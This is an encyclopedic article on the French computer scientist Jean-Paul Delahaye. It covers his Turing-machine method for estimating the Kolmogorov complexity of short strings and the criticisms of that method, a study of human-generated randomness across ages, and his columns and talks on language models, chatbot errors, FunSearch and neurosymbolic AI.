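In 2015 Delahaye called Kolmogorov complexity his main research subject. He had used related ideas in 1990s papers on compressing DNA sequences. From 2007 he published on the subject with Hector Zenil, who completed a doctorate at LIFL in 2011.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of 0s and 1s is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it on a fixed universal machine. A string that repeats 01 a million times has low complexity, because a very short program can print it. Two million coin tosses almost certainly produce a string that no program much shorter than the string itself can print. No program can calculate the complexity of every string, since that would require knowing which programs eventually stop.

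Researchers usually estimate complexity with compression software. A file's complexity is at most the length of its compressed version plus the length of the program that decompresses it. For a short string, the decompression program is much longer than the string and hides any difference between strings. In *Un método estable para la evaluación de la complejidad algorítmica* (2011), Zenil and Delahaye compressed 0101 with Mathematica. The result was several times longer than the original and as long as the result for 1011, which looks less regular.

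Their alternative uses the coding theorem, which Leonid Levin published in 1974. Suppose a computer runs a program whose bits come from coin tosses. The chance of getting a particular 10-bit program is 1/1024, and the chance of getting a particular 20-bit program is about one in a million. Strings with short programs therefore appear more often. According to the theorem, minus log₂ of a string's probability differs from its complexity by less than a constant that is the same for all strings. A string that makes up 1/1024 of the outputs therefore has an estimated complexity of 10 bits, and one that makes up 1/2048 has an estimated complexity of 11 bits.

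In *Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings* (2011), Delahaye and Zenil estimated these probabilities by running every small Turing machine and counting the outputs. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of instructions. With four states and two symbols, the table has eight entries, each with 18 options. In 16 of these, the machine writes one of two symbols, moves left or right, and enters one of four states. In the other two, it writes a symbol and halts. There are therefore 18⁸ = 11,019,960,576 such machines.

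There is generally no way to tell whether a running machine will ever stop, but mathematicians had already shown that any four-state machine started on a blank tape will run for ever if it is still running after 107 steps. Delahaye and Zenil could therefore stop each machine at that point without losing any outputs. The run took about nine days on a MacBook, and about 27% of the machines halted. They produced every string of up to 8 bits and some longer ones of up to 16 bits.

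The single digits 0 and 1 each made up 20.5% of the outputs, which gives them a complexity of 2.29 bits. Among 7-bit strings, 0000000 was the simplest at 18.03 bits, 0101010 had 18.68, and 0001011 was among the most complex at 21.57. This order is plausible, but the values are more than twice the lengths of the strings, so they are not the lengths of programs anyone would write.

Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues extended the method to five states in *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012). The team included Delahaye and Nicolas Gauvrit, his co-author on *Culturomics*. There are 22¹⁰ five-state machines (more than 2.5 × 10¹³), but symmetries and tests for obvious endless loops greatly reduced the work. The computation took 18 days on 25 processors and produced 99,608 different strings, including every string of up to 11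 bits, all but two of the 4,096 strings of 12 bits, and about half of those of 13 to 15 bits.

This time nobody knew the maximum running time. The longest-running halting machine known stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and nobody proved that this was the maximum until 2024. The team stopped every machine after 500 steps. It fitted a curve to the observed running times and estimated that it had missed a fraction of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷³ of the halting machines, which is far too low. In the team's sample of 12.3 billion machines, 50 halted between steps 500 and 5,000. By the team's figures, this is at most about 18 in every billion halting machines, too few to affect common strings. But the rarest strings appeared only about once in a billion outputs, so their values could be wrong.

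### Randomness and age

People are bad at imitating chance, and psychologists use this to test attention and self-control. A person inventing random coin tosses has to avoid habits such as alternating heads and tails. Earlier measures of randomness needed long, tedious sequences, but with the tables from the Turing machines, psychologists can rate a sequence of only a dozen choices.

Delahaye wrote *Human behavioral complexity peaks at age 25* (2017) with Gauvrit, Zenil and two others. They tested 3,429 people aged 4 to 91 online. Participants made up the results of 12 coin tosses and 10 rolls of a die, guessed 10 cards, pointed 10 times at one of nine circles, and blackened cells in a three-by-three grid to make a random-looking pattern. The researchers estimated the complexity of each answer and compared it with the average for all possible answers of the same kind.

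Complexity rose through childhood, peaked at around 25, declined slowly until about 60 and then fell faster. Between the ages of 25 and 60, people took longer over the tasks but gave answers of nearly the same complexity. All five tasks showed a similar curve, even though scores on the grid task barely correlated with scores on the other four.

Age explained only about 2% of the variation in complexity, so it predicts very little about any one person. Participants had chosen to take part, and over half had a graduate or postgraduate education. Each person took the test only once, so some of the apparent effect of ageing may come from differences between generations.

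It is also unclear whether a higher score means better imitation of chance. *A comparative evaluation of measures to assess randomness in human-generated sequences* found that such measures distinguished human sequences from random ones with success rates between about 70% and over 90%, but gave the human sequences higher complexity scores. A short string usually scores high if it uses every symbol about equally often, and chance often produces less even strings. The 25-year-olds may therefore have been better at avoiding patterns without being closer to real randomness.

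### How far to trust the values

The main objection to the method is that its values depend on the choice of machine. Anyone can design a universal machine that prints a chosen string when it receives a single bit, which makes that string extremely simple on that machine. Switching machines changes a string's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters for long strings but may far exceed the complexity value of a 10-bit string. Delahaye and his colleagues acknowledge in *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) that this constant can be arbitrarily large in practice.

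Delahaye compared the difficulty to choosing between thermometers that disagree by a fixed amount. The team combined results from a great many machines, and *Algorithmic complexity for psychology* (2014) describes the result as a kind of "mean complexity". This avoids relying on one unusual machine, but the mean still depends on which machines are included and how they are weighted.

Some evidence suggests that the results are stable. The rankings from the four-state and five-state runs agree closely, with a correlation of 0.93. Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012), in *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures*, also found that the values agree with the number of instructions used by the machines that produce each string. However, both checks use Turing machines of the same design.

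In *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (2020), Paul Vitányi, co-author of a standard textbook on Kolmogorov complexity, made the more fundamental criticism that the experiments ignore the constant in the coding theorem. The theorem's proof uses a machine that decodes a complicated code, so the constant must be much larger than 100 bits, while the complexities in question are below about 20. He concluded that the method is "only suggestive" and that nobody can prove it correct as it stands.

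Vitányi understates the length of the strings in the experiments, describing them as no longer than 5 bits, but a constant of that size would be far larger than the values for 11-bit strings too. The constant is an upper limit on the error. The actual error may be much smaller, but nobody knows how small. Delahaye and Zenil had argued in 2011 that the constant is common to all the values and should not affect their order. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, because it sets the same limit for every string but allows the error to vary within that limit. The values for 0000000 and 0001011 are only 3.5 bits apart, so differences in the error could change their order.

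Zenil replied within months, without Delahaye as a co-author, in *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity* (2020), which lists "rebuttal to Paul Vitányi's review" among its keywords. He argues that different methods suit strings of different lengths, and that the newer approach, despite its difficulties, is better grounded in the theory than some ordinary compression methods. That is a reason to use it where compression fails, but it does not limit the error for any particular string.

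In 2026 *Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic simplicity* applied the method to the training of neural networks. The tables have hardly grown since the five-state run, because each added state multiplies the number of machines by thousands. According to *On the Empirical Agreement Between Compression and Program-Execution Approaches to Algorithmic Complexity*, also from 2026, the tables still cover only strings of up to 12 or 13 bits.

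## What he has written about artificial intelligence

Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, Delahaye has returned to artificial intelligence several times. His expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s belonged to symbolic AI, while ChatGPT comes from the rival connectionist tradition, which is based on training networks of artificial neurons on data. In his January 2024 column, *Derrière les modèles massifs de langage* ("Behind large language models"), he explained how such a system produces text.

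A large language model is a neural network that estimates which word is likely to come next in any piece of text. Delahaye uses the example "Le chat joue avec une" ("The cat is playing with a"). A model might give *balle* (ball) a probability of 50%, *souris* (mouse) 33%, *pelote* (ball of wool) 16.8% and *fusée* (rocket) 0.2%. The program picks one of these words at random, weighted by their probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because the choice is random, the same question can produce different answers.

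The network learns its probabilities from real texts. If the next word in a training text is *souris*, a perfect prediction would have given it 100%, so the model's 33% counts as an error. The training program then slightly adjusts each of the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the error. Nobody has to label the texts, so developers can use enormous quantities of them. By Delahaye's figures, OpenAI used 600 billion words for GPT-3. A person who encountered one word a second, day and night, for fifty years would reach 1.6 billion.

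One of his comparisons between AI and people is misleading. He says Meta's Llama 2 has a vocabulary of about 32,000 words, while the average French person has 2,000 to 5,000. But the 32,000 items are tokens, many of them fragments of words, which the model can combine to form any word.

After this first stage, developers train the model further on dialogues. Then people rank its answers by preference, and the developers use the rankings to adjust the parameters again. Meta reported about a million human interventions of this kind for Llama 2. Delahaye concludes that artificial intelligence owes a great deal to human intelligence, and that a chatbot is not the objective, rational machine one might imagine, because a company has steered it. He also blames this later training for the chatbots' bland, well-meaning tone, which reminds him of politicians.

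### Grading the chatbots

Delahaye asked several chatbots questions and classed their answers as marvellous, slightly disappointing or hopeless. In one question, Alain arrives at a meeting before Bernard, and Claire also arrives before Bernard. The chatbot correctly replied that this does not settle whether Alain arrived before Claire, an answer Delahaye classed as marvellous. Another question described the same situation in different words, with Alain arriving before Bernard and Bernard arriving after Claire. The answer, which he classed as hopeless, was that Alain must have arrived before Claire, and it included a diagram as proof.

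Other failures were in elementary arithmetic. One answer included the rule that a product of odd numbers is odd, but gave 3¹⁰ as even. Another gave 101 as the only prime multiple of 3 between 100 and 200, although 101 is not a multiple of 3 and the only prime multiple of 3 is 3 itself. Delahaye warned that the answers vary from one attempt to the next and that the systems change quickly. His examples therefore illustrate kinds of error but give little indication of how often they occur.

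He also marked a wrong answer as good. He had asked which would land first if someone dropped a feather pillow and a solid steel cube, both weighing 200 grams, from the tenth floor of a building. The chatbot replied that they would land together, since all objects fall at the same speed without air resistance. Delahaye added that every system he tested got this right. But air resistance would slow the pillow much more than the cube, which would land in about two and a half seconds, several seconds before the pillow. The chatbot had given the textbook answer for a fall without air, a mistake that is easy to miss when marking.

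Delahaye calls the models black boxes because nobody can follow the calculations behind an answer step by step. Engineers develop them by trial and error without knowing exactly what is inside. Christophe Cerisara, a CNRS researcher whom Delahaye quotes throughout the column, thought the sources of answers were becoming easier to trace because new methods let a model retrieve documents.

Delahaye ends with a more personal speculation. He woke one morning still half in a dream and wondered how his brain could invent stories that he could never have thought of when awake. He asks whether people have something like a language model's probability function, which takes the current state of mind and supplies a possible continuation, second by second. This would explain why a dream can be coherent from one moment to the next and absurd as a whole, but so would many other mechanisms.

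Delahaye first quotes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then directing AI research at Meta, on how intelligent the models are. LeCun said that it is possible to handle language without thinking, and that AI systems learn far less well than people or even animals. Delahaye remarks that this reassuring view fits Meta's communications policy and that not all researchers share it. He then turns to the open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from technology. Its signatories, who included LeCun's fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, called for laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Delahaye adds only that the pause never happened. He gives readers a reason to discount LeCun's view but doesn't mention any of the signatories' reasons for alarm, such as the fear of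 losing control of the technology.

### The dangers he names

In March 2024, Delahaye gave a talk to cybersecurity specialists called "Intelligence artificielle générative : géniale et dangereuse" ("Generative AI: brilliant and dangerous"). The dangers he described were mostly criminal, according to *Compte-rendu du « Lundi de la cybersécurité » n°67* (Veron, 2024), a master's student's report for the organisers. Generative AI makes it easier to fake images and videos, write fraudulent messages tailored to each victim, and produce malicious software. Delahaye cited a study of 212 cases in which attackers had used it, and gave an example of how people get round the filters that developers add to block such uses. He also listed jobs that the technology was already affecting, including teaching, translation, journalism, illustration and programming.

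Audience members asked whether AI could ever match human intelligence. According to Veron's summary, Delahaye left the possibility open, because things that were once impossible may become possible, but he doubted that the systems of the time could completely replace human intelligence. He mentioned research on political forecasting as an area where AI might already do better than people.

Delahaye does not say how likely he thinks an AI catastrophe is, either in his main columns on AI or in this talk, as Veron reports it. He also does not propose any regulation of AI developers, and he describes the 2023 letter without arguing for or against a pause. He was much more willing to judge Bitcoin, whose basic design he called a mistake.

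### A record in a card game

Delahaye thought chatbots could be useful to mathematicians, even though people had laughed at their bad mathematics. His example, in *IA, jeu, set et math* (July 2024), was the card game SET. Each of its 81 cards has four features (number, shape, colour and filling), each with three possible values. Three cards form a SET if each feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. The Italian mathematician Giuseppe Pellegrino proved in 1970 that one can lay out at most 20 cards without any SET among them.

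With more features, the problem soon becomes too large for an exhaustive search. Eight features give 6,561 cards, and the best collection anyone had found contained 496. A team at Google DeepMind used a system called FunSearch, in which a language model writes short programs instead of answering the question directly. Each program rates the cards that could be added next. A conventional program uses the ratings to build a collection, checks that it contains no SET and counts the cards. The best programs go back into the model's instructions as examples. After more than two million programs, the team had found a larger collection. Delahaye gives its size as 518, but Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues reported 512 in *Nature*.

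FunSearch also improved a more general result. The largest possible collection for n features grows roughly like cⁿ, where c is a constant whose exact value is unknown. Pellegrino's 20 cards show that c is at least the fourth root of 20, or about 2.1147. Mathematicians had raised this lower limit to 2.2174 by 2002 and 2.2180 by 2022. The DeepMind team raised it to 2.2202, more than three times the progress of the previous twenty years. The team derived the new limit from a separate search for related objects called admissible sets. Delahaye writes that it follows from the eight-feature record, but that record gives a limit of only the eighth root of 512, or about 2.18.

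The language model can write any number of bad programs without harming the result, because the checking program rejects every invalid collection. Delahaye saw another advantage in the winning programs, which were short enough for researchers to read. The DeepMind team found ideas in them that improved the next search. He noted that none of the other methods tested, including genetic algorithms like the one his team had used on the prisoner's dilemma, had matched the new limit.

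A year later, *Plongée dans les magmas* ("A dive into magmas", June 2025) described a project in which language models had done much less. The mathematician Terence Tao launched this online collaboration in September 2024. The participants took 4,694 simple equations about an unspecified operation ∗ and asked, for each pair, whether the first equation implies the second. For instance, x = x ∗ x implies x = x ∗ (x ∗ x), because one can replace the x ∗ x in brackets by x. The reverse is false because, if ∗ is subtraction, x − (x − x) is always x but x − x is always 0.

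This gave 22 million questions, and the participants answered all of them within months. They wrote their proofs in Lean, a proof assistant that lets a computer check every step. Tao had expected the new AI tools to contribute significantly, but Delahaye quotes him as saying they had played a secondary role. Language models helped write some of the Lean code and the visualisation tools. On the main task, older theorem provers, which apply explicit logical rules, had so far done better than the language models.

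### The case for combining two kinds of AI

Delahaye compared connectionist and symbolic AI directly in *IA connexionniste et IA symbolique* (September 2025), asking in the subtitle whether their association is inevitable. He begins by conceding that language models now pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging written messages. He cites experiments by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, and limits the claim to conversations of a few minutes.

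Delahaye asked a chatbot to multiply 1,234 by 567. The correct answer is 699,678, but the chatbot answered 700,578, then 700,878 when he pointed out the mistake. He explains the failure by saying that the system predicts plausible digits instead of following the rules of multiplication. The wrong answers are consistent with this, since both are about the right size and end in the right two digits.

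Part of the difficulty comes from how a model divides numbers into tokens. If it groups digits in threes from the left, 24,324 becomes 243 and 24, while 1,299,334 becomes 129, 933 and 4. Adding these groups in order makes no sense. If it starts from the right, the groups are 324 and 24 for the first number and 334, 299 and 1 for the second. Then 324 + 334 = 658, 24 + 299 = 323, and the remaining 1 completes the answer, 1,323,658. Researchers have also tried labelling each digit with its position and training models on huge numbers of correct sums. According to Delahaye, these methods work for numbers up to about ten digits long but never produce real mastery.

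His evidence is weaker than his explanation. He ran the multiplication on ChatGPTFree, which is not an OpenAI site, and he does not say which model it used, though he does say that other models sometimes do better. The column also includes curves by the engineer John Loeber, who asked GPT-4 to add, subtract or multiply lists of random numbers between 1 and 100. Accuracy fell rapidly towards zero once the lists had more than eight numbers. But Loeber made only 20 attempts for each length, and GPT-4 was more than two years old when the column appeared.

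The simplest remedy is to let the model call a calculator, as Delahaye says Claude and Gemini do. He considers outside help unavoidable for facts such as the time or a share price, and compares it to the way our senses connect us to the world. Arithmetic and logic are different because a network could, in principle, learn them from examples. The two schools disagree about whether it can learn them perfectly. A model's use of a calculator does not settle the question, since people who know long multiplication use calculators too.

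Delahaye credits symbolic AI with three advantages. Its users know what knowledge a system contains and can trace its answers. It is usually reliable and easy to correct when it is wrong, whereas the only known way to make an image generator draw a correct reflection in a mirror was to show it thousands more pictures of mirrors. It also needs little electricity.

The first two are real advantages on tasks that people can reduce to rules. In 1979, MYCIN, an expert system from Stanford, matched the best specialists in bacterial infections. But Delahaye also reports that neural networks overtook symbolic programs in translation and at the game of go, where rules written by people had not been enough. A symbolic system is easier to understand partly because it is given less to do. Clear rules also don't guarantee complete answers, as he and Mathieu had found with forward chaining.

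Delahaye overstates how much electricity is used to train language models. He writes that training takes about 1.5% of the world's electricity and that this share should double by 2030. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency gives 1.5% as the share used by all data centres in 2024, about 415 terawatt-hours. That includes websites, file storage, video and other services, so the figure for training must be much lower. Delahaye also quotes the agency as saying that the AI centres under construction will use twenty times as much as today's, but the agency says this only of the largest ones.

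Delahaye relies mainly on the psychologist Gary Marcus to argue that AI needs both neural networks and symbol manipulation. Marcus borrows a distinction from Daniel Kahneman. System 1 is fast and automatic, and we use it to understand at once who "he" is in "The teacher sent the dunce to the headmaster because he was misbehaving." System 2 is slow and deliberate, and we need it to do a long calculation or check System 1's answers. Marcus thinks that neural networks resemble System 1 and that only symbol manipulation can supply the equivalent of System 2. Researchers call the combination neurosymbolic AI.

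Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, held the opposite view. In a 2020 interview that Delahaye quotes, Hinton said that the brain contains no symbolic structures, only large patterns of neural activity, and that deep learning would eventually be able to do everything. This is a serious reply to Marcus, because System 2 also runs on neurons, and if a brain can learn to reason by rules, an artificial network might too. Delahaye answers that such "neural extremism" is becoming rare and that nearly all specialists now accept that success is uncertain. He cites no survey to support this, and Hinton gave the interview two years before ChatGPT was released.

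The same year, he put the case more strongly to teachers in a round table on AI and education with Agrebi and Durand at the éTIC 6 conference in Le Mans, *IA : Enjeux scientifiques, sociaux et environnementaux et défis pour l'éducation*. He wrote on one slide that it is impossible to teach a pure language model the algorithm for addition, and that most systems therefore now include conventional algorithms as well. In his September column he had treated the question as open. The claim of impossibility is also hard to reconcile with *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024), in which Sean McLeish and colleagues trained a network on additions of up to 20 digits and reached 99% accuracy on additions of 100 digits. They marked the position of each digit, one of the ideas Delahaye had described. The result shows that a network can add numbers far longer than those in its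 training examples, but this network was specialised and still made mistakes, so it does not prove that a general chatbot can master addition.

The slides also give a different figure for electricity, at least "100 TW" a year, by which he presumably means terawatt-hours. That is about a quarter of what all data centres used in 2024 and a more plausible amount for AI.

### Finding proofs and checking them

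In the late 1990s, in *Les ordinateurs mathématiciens !*, Delahaye asked whether artificial intelligence would triumph at mathematics as it had at chess. He was still cautious at the end of the September 2025 column, writing that generative AI had helped to prove some interesting theorems but that nobody knew whether progress in neurosymbolic AI would really serve mathematical research. He thought generative AI was still far from replacing two older tools: programs that find proofs automatically and proof assistants that check them.

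His doubts about AI's ability to find proofs were the least justified. In July 2025, the month he tested ChatGPTFree with his multiplication, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of six problems, a gold-medal score, at the International Mathematical Olympiad for secondary-school pupils. Although this was not research, because Olympiad problems already have known solutions, the models found complete proofs and wrote them in ordinary language, without a theorem prover or other symbolic help.

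Proof assistants, however, have found a new use alongside neural networks. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved three of the six problems at the 2024 Olympiad, uses a neural network to generate proof steps in Lean, which accepts a step only if explicit rules allow it. This makes Lean symbolic AI in Delahaye's sense. FunSearch similarly uses a conventional program to check a neural network's output. The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics of June 2026, quoted in the press review of the Poitiers mathematics laboratory LMA (2026), also mentions symbolic and neural methods together and suggests that they may already mark the start of an important chapter in the history of mathematics.

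AlphaProof supports his case for combining the two approaches, but the 2025 Olympiad results count against the stronger idea that a network needs symbolic parts to reason well enough to find a proof. Lean can automatically confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but mathematicians still have to make sure the statement is the one they meant.
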